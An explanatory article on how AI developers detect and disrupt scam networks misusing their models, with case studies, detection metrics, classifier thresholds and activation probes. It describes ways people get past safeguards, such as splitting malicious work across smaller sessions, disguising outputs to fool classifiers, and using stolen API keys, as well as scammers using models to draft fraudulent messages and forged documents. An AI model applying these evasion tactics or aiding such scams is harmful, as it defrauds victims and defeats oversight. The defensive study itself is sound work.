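# How AI developers detect and disrupt scam operations on their own platforms

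## Scam operations as users of AI models, and what a developer can see

A scam operation is an organised group that deceives people into handing over money. Unlike a lone fraudster, it has staff, supervisors and a division of labour. These groups now use commercial AI models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write, translate and automate messages to victims. The developers forbid this, search their platforms for it, ban the accounts they find, and pass leads to other companies and the authorities.

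Most public knowledge of this work comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a developer describes misuse it found on its platform and how it responded. A developer can describe only the operations it caught, and it chooses which of those to publish. The reports are therefore good evidence of how particular operations worked, but not of how common such operations are.

### Types of scam, and the three stages

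Five types of scam recur in the published cases, including those in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Romance scammers pose as romantic partners and then ask for more and more money. Investment scammers persuade victims to put money into companies or trading platforms that do not exist. Task scammers offer pay for trivial online work, then demand a payment before victims can withdraw their supposed earnings. Recovery scammers target people who have already lost money to fraud and promise to get it back for a fee. Scammers who impersonate officials tell their targets that they have committed an offence and must pay a fine.

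One group may run several types of scam at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network whose members used dating personas to build trust and then steered the conversation towards cryptocurrency and gold trading, while others in the network posed as police or gambling sites. A detector designed only for romance scams would stop recognizing the scam when the conversation turned to trading.

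OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three stages: the ping (making first contact), the zing (stirring the target's emotions) and the sting (taking the money). In an invented example, the ping is a text message to a retired surveyor from a scammer posing as a recruiter, who offers him a fake job rating hotels online for half an hour a day. When the surveyor replies, he is added to a group chat where the scammers, posing as other workers, post pictures of their earnings. After his first evening, a web page shows a fake balance of £180 and a bonus that expires at midnight. The zing is the excitement and hurry this creates. The sting comes when he tries to withdraw the £180. The scammers demand a £400 deposit to unlock the account and, after he pays it, more money for a tax settlement.

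The stages can overlap. OpenAI points out that a first text message offering an absurdly high wage is both ping and zing. Operations deliver the ping by text message, messaging app, social media post or paid advertisement. OpenAI's investigators judge that the choice of channel significantly affects whether a scam reaches its victims, regardless of how much AI the operation uses. In the surveyor's case, a model could have written the text message, the group chat and the replies to his questions, but it would have had no part in sending the message to his phone or moving his £400.

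### What scam operations ask of a model

Scam operations use AI models mostly for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and reports that most of their exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks of this kind. The next most common use was drafting messages to targets, text for fake company websites, and social media posts.

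One group had the model write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts, then write messages in their voices. Its members often pasted in what appeared to be a target's latest reply and asked the model to continue the conversation. Another group staged a chat among half a dozen supposed investors, some keen and some hesitant, for a single newcomer, and had ChatGPT translate the entire exchange from Chinese at once. Operations also ask for images. The network that OpenAI described in July 2026 generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens.

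Scam operations can also use AI models for office work. A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft staff announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and keep its accounts. Some of its workers asked what criminal penalties people face for running online scams.

OpenAI concluded from these cases that scammers were mostly using AI to carry out their existing methods faster and at greater scale, not to design new kinds of scam. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the announcement that accompanied the findings, that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks". The conclusion fits the cases, though it rests on what people typed into one company's models. The data would not have included an operation that had built something new on another developer's model, or on an open-weight model (one that anyone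 can download and run beyond its developer's monitoring). Scammers' use of AI may also be changing. By February 2026 OpenAI had found a Cambodian network that combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot that talked to targets, which the company called an unusual combination.

Scams that follow the old playbooks are hard to detect because their requests can look innocent. A request to translate "Did you eat today? I miss you" looks the same whether it comes from a husband or a scammer. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone", where the words alone could indicate innocent use or abuse, and says its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. The scammers' office work helps investigators, because an account that translates love letters and also allocates dormitory beds is much harder to explain than one that only translates love letters.

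### What a developer can see

A developer can see a user's prompts, any files or images the user uploads, and the model's outputs. It can also see data about the account. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects names and contact details, payment information and transaction history, IP addresses, device identifiers, time zones and the time of each request, and it estimates a user's general location from the IP address. Under the same policy, OpenAI also receives information from outside security partners and monitors content to prevent fraud and misuse. Data about payments, devices and networks can link accounts whose conversations look unrelated. Investigators use the term "account cluster" for a set of accounts that they judge to have one operator.

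Developers can see less when businesses use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send prompts and receive outputs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the scores that automated detectors gave them. Some approved customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts and outputs, so investigators who receive a lead have no past conversations to review. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, while some serious risks are visible only across several. It was previewing a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to address this problem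 while keeping the commitment to zero data retention.

The developer also knows less about the end users of API traffic than about the customer who holds the account. It knows even less when the traffic comes through reseller networks, which hold many accounts and sell access to a model through them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to the company's models to get its approval first. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to close unapproved resellers' accounts, but the company still has to find them.

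A developer cannot see most of a scam. It does not know whether anyone received the message its model drafted, it sees the victim's reply only if the scammer pastes it in, and it does not see the payment. Estimates of harm therefore rely largely on what the scammers themselves write, such as a status report that a supervisor asks ChatGPT to tidy up, and OpenAI repeatedly notes that it cannot verify those figures. A developer also cannot see what the same group does with a competitor's model, and OpenAI reported that the groups it bans increasingly appear to use more than one model.

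Other companies hold information that the AI developer lacks. A messaging service knows which phone number registered an account, how many strangers the account has written to and which groups it has created. If the service encrypts messages end to end, as WhatsApp does, it cannot read them in transit and learns their content mainly when a recipient reports a chat. A bank sees the payer, the amount, the receiving account and whether the payer has sent money there before, but it usually doesn't know what story persuaded the payer. The AI developer sees that story as scammers draft it, often in their own language and sometimes before any victim has read it.

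A case from October 2025 shows how these partial views can be combined. A network probably based in Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, and one reached an OpenAI investigator. The message included an invitation to a WhatsApp group, which let the investigator see the scam from the victim's side. After WhatsApp banned groups linked to the network, the operators generated messages blaming a competitor for reporting them falsely. Developers can't count on scammers texting their staff, so they ordinarily exchange indicators, which are traces such as a web domain, phone number or network address that another company can search for in its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that AI companies' findings are especially valuable to the hosting and software firms upstream of them and to the social media platforms downstream.

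### The layers of defence

Developers' rules cover both fraud and conduct on the platform. OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans scams, phishing, falsified documents and fake personas that mislead people. Anthropic's policy also forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts, return under a new account after a ban, pay with stolen cards or resell access without authorisation. These conduct rules are useful against scam operations because the developer can establish a breach from its own records, without proving what happened to a victim.

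Developers train models to recognise and refuse requests for fraudulent content, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. This first defence takes few resources and works immediately, but the model can judge a request only by what the conversation contains. It can refuse to write a script for cheating pensioners, but it has little reason to refuse a scammer's translation request if nothing in the conversation reveals the fraud.

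Developers use usage classifiers, automated models that score prompts, outputs or whole accounts for signs of a given misuse. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that it has prompted or specially trained for this purpose, and several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects what looks like an attempt to generate spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Classifier results also help the company decide whether to act against the account.

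Developers next combine evidence, first within an account and then across accounts. Anthropic monitors some kinds of use, including possible cyber misuse, by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together, which reveals behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Its analysts compare sudden spikes in an account's activity with normal patterns of use, and they check outside data on known threats against internal records. To link separate accounts into a cluster, developers use the sign-up, payment and network data described above.

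Human investigators then take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they review what the actor was doing and how, and establish who is behind it where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies. When relevant, it shares the findings with governments and other companies. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar process of automated detection, user reports and human review, followed by warnings, restrictions or termination, with a right of appeal.

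Cases do not always pass through these layers in order. OpenAI's investigation of the network it described in July 2026 began when WhatsApp sent it a lead, which was the last step in WhatsApp's own process.

Publication is the most visible form of sharing. OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, which covered five state-linked hacking groups that the company had disrupted with Microsoft. It began reporting on scam networks about a year later. By October 2025, according to Nimmo and colleagues, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, including influence campaigns and malware developers.

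### Measuring a detector

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real misuse that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts (or conversations) that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse. As an invented example, suppose that scam operations run 200 of a platform's 100,000 accounts, and that a classifier sorts the accounts as follows.

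| | Scam accounts | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 998 | 1,158 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,802 | 98,842 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Recall is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is 998 out of 99,800, or 1 per cent. Both figures sound respectable. Yet precision is 160 out of 1,158, about 14 per cent, so a developer that banned every flagged account would remove six innocent users for each scammer. The cause is the rarity of scammers. If *p* is the share of accounts that scam operations run, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

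precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

and when *p* is very small the innocent accounts dominate the sum below the line even though the classifier clears 99 per cent of them.

A better classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, would raise precision in this example to about 62 per cent. Applying the existing classifier to a group of accounts in which scammers are ten times as common, such as accounts that share some trace with a known operation, would have the same effect. This is why developers use leads and account linking, and why they have a person review a flag before they impose a serious penalty. Some innocent accounts will always resemble guilty ones. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, and a user who pastes in a suspicious message to check it submits the same words as the person who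 wrote it.

Recall is the hardest of the three quantities to measure in practice. Reviewers can calculate precision by checking the 1,158 flagged accounts. But the 40 missed accounts are among the 98,842 that the classifier did not flag, and a developer can learn about such misses only by sampling unflagged accounts, testing the classifier on misuse the developer has planted, or receiving reports from outside the company.

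## OpenAI's Date Bait and False Witness cases: reconstructing a scam network from its accounts

After a classifier or a lead points to a set of accounts, a human investigator has to work out what the people behind them are doing. Two cases OpenAI published in February 2026 show this stage. In Date Bait, a scam operation ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. In False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers and the FBI to target people who had already lost money to fraud.

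OpenAI does not say what first led it to either operation, how it linked the accounts in each cluster, how many accounts there were, or when they were active. In the same publication, it does credit Meta with the lead that exposed a likely Russian influence account. The two scam cases therefore show only how analysts interpret accounts they have already found.

### Date Bait, from the advertisement to the "kill"

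Date Bait consisted of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. According to OpenAI, its members used ChatGPT to write promotional texts for a high-end dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis", and ran them as paid advertisements on social media. They targeted men with luxurious tastes by choosing keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining".

A man who followed the link reached an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked him to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. Ordinary online businesses use such links and codes to track which advertisement brought in each customer. OpenAI compares the workflow to a sales programme.

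On Telegram the operation combined automated messages with human staff who used ChatGPT. The receptionist sent increasingly romantic and explicit messages, then invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The platform displayed profiles of supposedly available women and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes.

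Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and the romance scam became a task scam. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. The man might have to buy a VIP card, then pay to support a "chosen girl" in a competition, then put down a hotel deposit.

The scammers called the final extraction of money the "kill". They invented further fees for it, such as a "verification deposit". In a letter that one scammer shared with ChatGPT, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error in the LoveCode system, and promised a bonus of nearly 40 million rupiah in return. OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000, but this appears to be a mistake, because 20.5 million rupiah was worth about $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates. When a victim had paid as much as he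 could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case closed.

### False Witness and the imaginary law firms

The operators of the False Witness accounts ran a recovery scam. OpenAI found that they had used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms. Some of these firms then appeared in social media posts and advertisements offering to recover stolen money. The operators also impersonated real attorneys and the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that takes reports of online fraud. On one imitation of the IC3 website, the "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account.

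The scammers told targets that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which has no role in recovering money for fraud victims. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, but then demanded money in advance, including a 15 per cent "service fee" before the victim could receive the supposedly recovered funds. Victims had to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots as proof.

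The scammers again used the model most often for translation. They sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. They used some accounts to generate forged credentials, such as a New York State Bar Association membership card, and others to produce confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

### From prompts to an organisation

In OpenAI's 2025 talk *Scams in the Age of AI*, Jack Stubbs, an investigator at the company and a former Reuters correspondent, said that his team combines OpenAI's own models with human expertise and targeted "deep dive" investigation. The published cases suggest what investigators look for. In Date Bait, the most revealing prompts were about running the operation rather than persuading victims. Users used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers,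 track the performance of a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team", and produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value in rupiah.

The invented platform from the earlier example, with 200 scam accounts among 100,000, shows how much such records help identify scam accounts. The odds that a given account belongs to a scam operation are about 1 to 500. If scam accounts are five times as likely as innocent ones to translate flirtatious messages, finding such messages raises the odds to 1 to 100. If scam accounts are also a hundred times as likely to track a team of people who write those messages, finding that tracking makes the odds even. A daily list of how much to extract from each person might be a thousand times as common among scam accounts, and finding one would then raise the odds to 1,000 to 1.

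This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, but sometimes they aren't. For example, a novelist writing about a scam centre could ask for the love letters, the staff reports and the "kill" list. What users say about themselves can also be weak evidence on its own. OpenAI reports that one Date Bait user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice, which could have been a joke.

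Investigators can rule out that a user is writing fiction by finding the same material in use outside the platform. The scammers bought advertisements for Klub Romantis, for example, which a novelist would have no reason to do. In False Witness, OpenAI found some of the invented lawyers on a range of websites, with profile pictures that the scammers had apparently copied from social media or generated with AI. The same lawyer sometimes appeared at several firms. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state bar licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist.

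The order of events matters when investigators match text in this way. A user who drafts an advertisement with ChatGPT before it appears is probably involved in the scam, because a wary user checking the advertisement could paste in its words only afterwards. OpenAI gives dates for one such match in an influence operation. A Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and a website published it the next day. OpenAI gives no comparable dates for the two scams.

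Public matches can also help connect accounts, since two users who both write copy for LoveCode are probably linked. Developers can also use the payment, device and network data they hold. The Date Bait users asked ChatGPT how to integrate OpenAI's API, which may have helped investigators connect them with the API customer, though OpenAI does not say so.

### Judging where an operation is based

OpenAI judges that both operations "very likely originated in Cambodia". For Date Bait, it cites a few users who described themselves as scam workers there, and a mix of Chinese-speaking supervisors and foreign staff that fits public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in the country. For False Witness, it cites only the fit with public reporting. Its investigators may well have had stronger evidence from account data, but readers cannot check it.

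OpenAI explains its reasoning more fully in another case in the same publication. The users of one set of accounts wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, but they prompted in the simplified characters used in mainland China, rather than the traditional characters usual in Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. Working hours would have been less useful evidence in Date Bait because Cambodia and Jakarta share a time zone.

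News reports make the Cambodian explanation more plausible but do not identify this group. In The Jakarta Post's *Over 1400 Indonesians leave Cambodian scam groups in five days* (2026), published the month before OpenAI's cases, the Indonesian ambassador said that law enforcement would determine whether the returning workers had committed fraud willingly or under threat of violence. The people who typed the Date Bait prompts may also have been coerced. Tracing an account to a scam centre does not show whether its user was free to leave or who runs the centre.

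OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) qualifies its claims about origin with phrases including "likely" for one Cambodian network, "very likely" for a Nigerian one and "highly likely" for a scam centre in Myanmar. OpenAI attaches no numbers to these phrases in its scam cases. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. If OpenAI's investigators use the words in the same way, there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that Date Bait was run from somewhere other than where OpenAI places it.

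The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst might judge Cambodia 85 per cent likely from many device records or from one user's remark, and should tell the reader which. OpenAI gives a likelihood for False Witness but almost no information that readers could use to judge confidence.

Analysts also need to consider rival explanations. In an OpenAI discussion in October 2025, Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, described an operation that followed the Russian government's priorities so closely that it looked state-run. But its users also wrote promotional material for small Russian companies and for unlicensed online gambling. Here too, the operators' side business changed the assessment, and Nimmo concluded that the operation was probably a commercial public relations firm with several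 clients.

### What the headings can establish

OpenAI describes each case under the headings actor, behaviour, completions and impact. The first two come from an established way of analysing online deception. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) proposed that companies and regulators examine disinformation campaigns by asking who is behind them, what techniques they use and what they publish. OpenAI replaces "content" with "completions", a technical term for a model's outputs, and adds impact. François wrote the paper while at Graphika, a network-analysis company where Stubbs and Nimmo have also worked.

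"Actor" covers the operators' identity and location, which OpenAI mostly infers. It does not publicly name a person, company or compound in either scam case. "Behaviour" covers how the operation worked, from first contact to payment. OpenAI can document the part that passed through its models and can check the websites and advertisements directly, but it must reconstruct the Telegram stage from what the scammers pasted into the models or automated with them.

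A developer's evidence is strongest for "completions" because it holds the outputs. It can establish that an account generated a false bar membership card, but not that any victim saw it. François observed that content is the part of a disinformation campaign that outsiders can most easily examine, since every user can see a social media post. An AI model's outputs are harder for outsiders to examine because they are private until someone publishes them, and outsiders see only the redacted examples that the developer selects.

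The developer can't see most of the events that determine a scam's "impact". Scam payments don't leave a public trace like the followers and views that OpenAI can count for influence operations. OpenAI rates the reach of those operations on a public six-point measure called the Breakout Scale.

### How many victims?

OpenAI opens the Date Bait case by describing the operation as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Sophia (2026) repeated this estimate for Reuters within a day of publication. But under the impact heading, OpenAI says only that the scammers' own inputs suggest they may have been interacting with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, and that it cannot verify either figure. Targets are people the scammers are talking to, many of whom never pay.

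The income figure does not establish the number of victims either. "Hundreds of victims" is possible, but it depends on the average loss, which OpenAI does not give. Suppose the operation took $5,000 a day, or $150,000 a month. An average loss of $300 would mean 500 victims a month. An average of $1,200, roughly the sum in the LoveCode letter, would mean 125, and an average of $12,000 would mean only 12 or 13.

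The scammers' records could be wrong in either direction. Workers have reason to exaggerate their progress to a supervisor, and a "kill" value is only a forecast of what someone might pay. But supervisors need reasonably accurate accounts to run the business, so these records deserve more trust than anything the scammers told their victims. OpenAI would also have missed any business the group conducted without its models.

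If Date Bait's chatbot receptionist ran on OpenAI's API, the targets' messages passed through the company's systems, and investigators might have been able to count separate conversations instead of relying on a staff report. That count would have measured how many people the operation reached, though not how many paid. OpenAI calls the scammers' inputs its primary source and does not mention such a count.

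False Witness has better outside support than Date Bait. The scammers' inputs suggested that individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI again could not verify this, but it reports that the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public alerts about the scam. The FBI's August 2025 alert describes fictitious law firms that impersonate real lawyers, claim government connections, ask for payment in cryptocurrency and target the elderly in particular.

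The methods described in the FBI's alert closely match those in OpenAI's account, but the FBI names no firm or network and doesn't mention Cambodia or AI. Some details in the alert also differ from OpenAI's account, such as WhatsApp groups where victims meet supposed foreign bank officials. The alert is good evidence that this kind of scam exists and harms people, but weak evidence of how much of that harm the False Witness accounts caused.

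The same limit applies to the best available figure for losses. In an earlier alert, from June 2024, the FBI said that cryptocurrency scam victims had reported losing more than $9.9 million to fictitious law firms between February 2023 and February 2024. This figure comes from victims rather than from scammers' claims, but it covers every such scheme reported to the FBI, and OpenAI does not say whether False Witness was active in that period. It also excludes unreported losses.

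Scammers continued to impersonate the complaint centre after OpenAI announced its bans. In July 2026 the FBI warned of fake agents who contacted fraud victims through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, and of AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI official appeared to direct people to a fake complaint website. The FBI did not attribute either scheme to a particular group, so the False Witness operators may have returned, or others may have been using the same idea.

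## Anthropic's 2025 fraud cases: what usage classifiers catch

Investigators can reconstruct an operation like Date Bait only after something has drawn their attention to its accounts. No team of people could read everything that users send to a large AI model, so developers have usage classifiers score it first. This works better for some kinds of fraud than others, as four cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) illustrate. In some of these cases the requests themselves pointed to a crime, while in another they were for friendly messages.

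### Four services for fraudsters

A Telegram bot wrote messages for romance scammers, who could ask it, for example, to compliment a potential victim. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. It used other models to make profile images, and it supported scams aimed at people in the United States, Japan and Korea. Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users across all its models, and Anthropic does not estimate how many victims they reached.

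In the card-fraud case, a Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to maintain an invitation-only website that checked whether stolen credit cards still worked and resold them. Claude wrote software that ran these checks in bulk, with features meant to keep them from attracting attention.

Another criminal used Claude to profile people whose computers were infected with "stealer" malware, which copies personal data such as browsing records. Claude sorted the websites in the stolen records into categories such as social media and games, and ranked each victim's interests by how often they visited each site. The criminal demonstrated the method on a Russian-language hacking forum, where people have reason to exaggerate what their tools can do.

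The remaining case was a service offering synthetic identities, which are fictitious people made from a mix of real and invented personal details. Anthropic reports that the service's operator used Claude for parts of its infrastructure. It gives no other reliable details, because the published text repeats the description of the card store word for word, apparently by mistake.

Anthropic does not say what detection it added after any of these four cases, though it is more specific about other crimes in the same publication. After a hacker used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, the company began developing a classifier for that type of activity. After another criminal sold ransomware written with Claude, Anthropic introduced new ways to detect users who upload, modify or generate malware. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its announcement that it planned to prioritise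 further research on fraud. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reported that the company had banned the accounts involved and tightened its filters, but had not published technical indicators. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tighter filters cover fraud.

These cases are also a poor sample of what classifiers catch. Anthropic's threat-intelligence team looks for severe misuse that existing detection might miss, so an operation that a classifier stops on its first day is unlikely to appear in a report. In the one automatic success in the August 2025 report, Anthropic's systems banned two of four accounts created by a North Korean hacking group before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. There was no conversation for a classifier to score, but the group had used network addresses and domains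 that security researchers had already linked to North Korea.

### From text to score

A developer that builds a classifier must first decide whether to score each prompt, each reply, or the two together. Suppose a scammer asks a model to "answer client 14 as Mia and bring up her uncle's trading tips", and the model replies with three warm sentences about an uncle. The reply looks suspicious only when read with the prompt.

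Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same problem in safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier classifiers scored prompts and replies separately, and attackers could get past them by disguising the reply. A classifier that scored prompt and reply together cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but needed 50 per cent more computing power.

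The developer then needs examples labelled harmful or harmless. Anthropic generated artificial examples for its weapons classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. A constitution for fraud might permit writing dialogue for a novel about a con man but forbid writing a reply to a real scam target.

Labelling whole conversations is imprecise, because most of what a criminal types is harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a more precise method used at the AI company Reflection AI. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and then answered a fixed set of policy questions about every chunk. If an answer was uncertain, the model went on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers.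 A chunk received a label only if every path led to the same verdict.

Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of cyber misuse at Google DeepMind whose training data included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are innocent prompts that closely resemble attacks. A fraud classifier would need messages between real couples, honest sales pitches, and suspicious texts that worried recipients paste in to check. Without these, it might learn to flag messages just because they express affection or mention money.

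The finished classifier gives each piece of text a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. One way to choose is to put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total:

cost = *a* × (false positive rate) + *b* × (1 − recall)

Suppose a threshold of 0.5 gives a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 4 per cent, while a threshold of 0.8 gives 70 per cent and 0.5 per cent. If the developer gives both errors the same weight (*a* = *b* = 1), the weighted errors are 0.14 and 0.305, and the lower threshold is better. If it considers false positives ten times as serious as misses (*a* = 10, *b* = 1), the weighted errors are 0.5 and 0.35, and the higher threshold is better. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted error,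 with the heaviest weight on false positives in traffic unrelated to cyber security. They then measured the error on separate examples, because a threshold usually performs better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones.

### Blocking a reply or queuing an account

The right weights depend on what happens after a flag. A classifier that blocks replies in real time has to produce a result within moments, often before the conversation has revealed much, and every false positive interrupts an innocent user, which favours a high threshold. A classifier that queues accounts for review can use more evidence, although the scammer will already have the reply. A false positive then affects the innocent user only if the reviewer also gets it wrong, so the developer can set a lower threshold, limited mainly by how many accounts its reviewers can examine.

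Developers can check for misuse both in real time and afterwards. For its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers that block replies in real time, and more powerful ones that later search for attempts to defeat the safeguards. For general enforcement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes tracking each user's violations, with rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or review. Staff audit the classifiers and decide difficult cases. The company does not publish the rules.

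A weak classifier can still find almost every scam account if its scores are added up over each account. Suppose that it flags 10 per cent of a scammer's conversations and 1 per cent of an innocent user's, and that each has 100 conversations in a month. If a single flag put an account in the review queue, 63 per cent of innocent users would be queued. If the rule required five flags, the queue would include only about 0.3 per cent of innocent users but about 98 per cent of scammers.

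This calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, and they often don't. A bank employee who trains colleagues to recognise fraud might trigger the same false flag every day and eventually exceed any threshold. Counting flags also ignores how conversations relate to each other, which is why Anthropic analyses summaries of them for some kinds of misuse.

A safeguard that considers only one piece of work at a time can miss misuse, as later cases from other fields show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work among smaller sessions. Another user was buying restricted goods for Russian customers through intermediaries, which Anthropic found hard to detect because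 each quote request or supplier search looked ordinary. Detection is even harder when an operation also divides its work among many accounts, as a network of fake dating apps did in 2026.

Adding up scores also works badly when an account does not correspond to one user. In the same 2026 publication, Anthropic describes a hacker who used a stolen API key for about three weeks, partly to develop another shop for stolen card data. Any score based on that traffic would have counted against the key's rightful owner. If the Telegram romance bot reached Claude through a single API account, that account's total would have combined the requests of thousands of people. This would have made the bot easier to find but would not have separated one scammer from another. Anthropic lets API customers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user so that it can pinpoint violations, but this is voluntary,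 and the operator of a scam bot has no reason to do it.

### Why fraud is hard to recognise

A flirtatious message or an investment pitch is harmful only if it is used to deceive someone, which the text may not show, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who receives them.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams that turn into investment fraud, tested three filters that companies offer to software developers. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam conversations, each covering seven days, as well as sets of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. The romance conversations included only the trust-building stages, before anyone asked for money, and experts checked 40 per cent of them for realism. The researchers ran every message through each filter and counted a conversation as flagged if any message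 in it triggered the filter.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 per cent of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language, and 75.6 per cent of the shopping scams, but only 2 per cent of the romance conversations. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8 per cent of the romance conversations. However, the researchers inspected the romance flags from all three filters and judged every one to be mistaken, so none of the filters had identified a romance scam as a scam. The Moderation API, for example, had classified a gentle joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

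The results show that message-by-message filters can miss this type of fraud completely, but the tests did not include the classifiers that OpenAI or Anthropic run internally. The Moderation API and the third filter, Google's Perspective, look mainly for abusive language and missed the tax scams too. The researchers recommend analysing whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. An AI developer could spot that pattern only if the scammers used its model for both stages.

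Some of Anthropic's four cases were probably easier to detect than others. Code that checks stolen cards in bulk has few innocent uses, and malware logs contain other people's browsing histories. The wording of the bot's compliments had no comparable sign of fraud, so a classifier would have needed to see accompanying instructions that revealed their purpose, if the bot sent any.

### Probes: classifiers that read a model's activations

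Scoring a conversation with a second language model is expensive. If the second model is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of running the service. A probe is a small classifier that reuses work the first model has already done. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers representing the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

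score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the labelled harmful examples score high and the harmless ones score low.

The probe then has to combine the scores of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts worked poorly on long ones. Averaging the scores can hide a short harmful passage in pages of innocent text, so they designed versions that respond to the highest-scoring token or short stretch. The same problem would arise if a scammer's day of routine translation included one line about a victim's "kill" value.

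Probes are usually less accurate than the best language-model classifiers, so developers often combine the two. The system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google now uses probes against cyber misuse of Gemini. Anthropic similarly uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers. It estimates that this requires about 1 per cent more computing.

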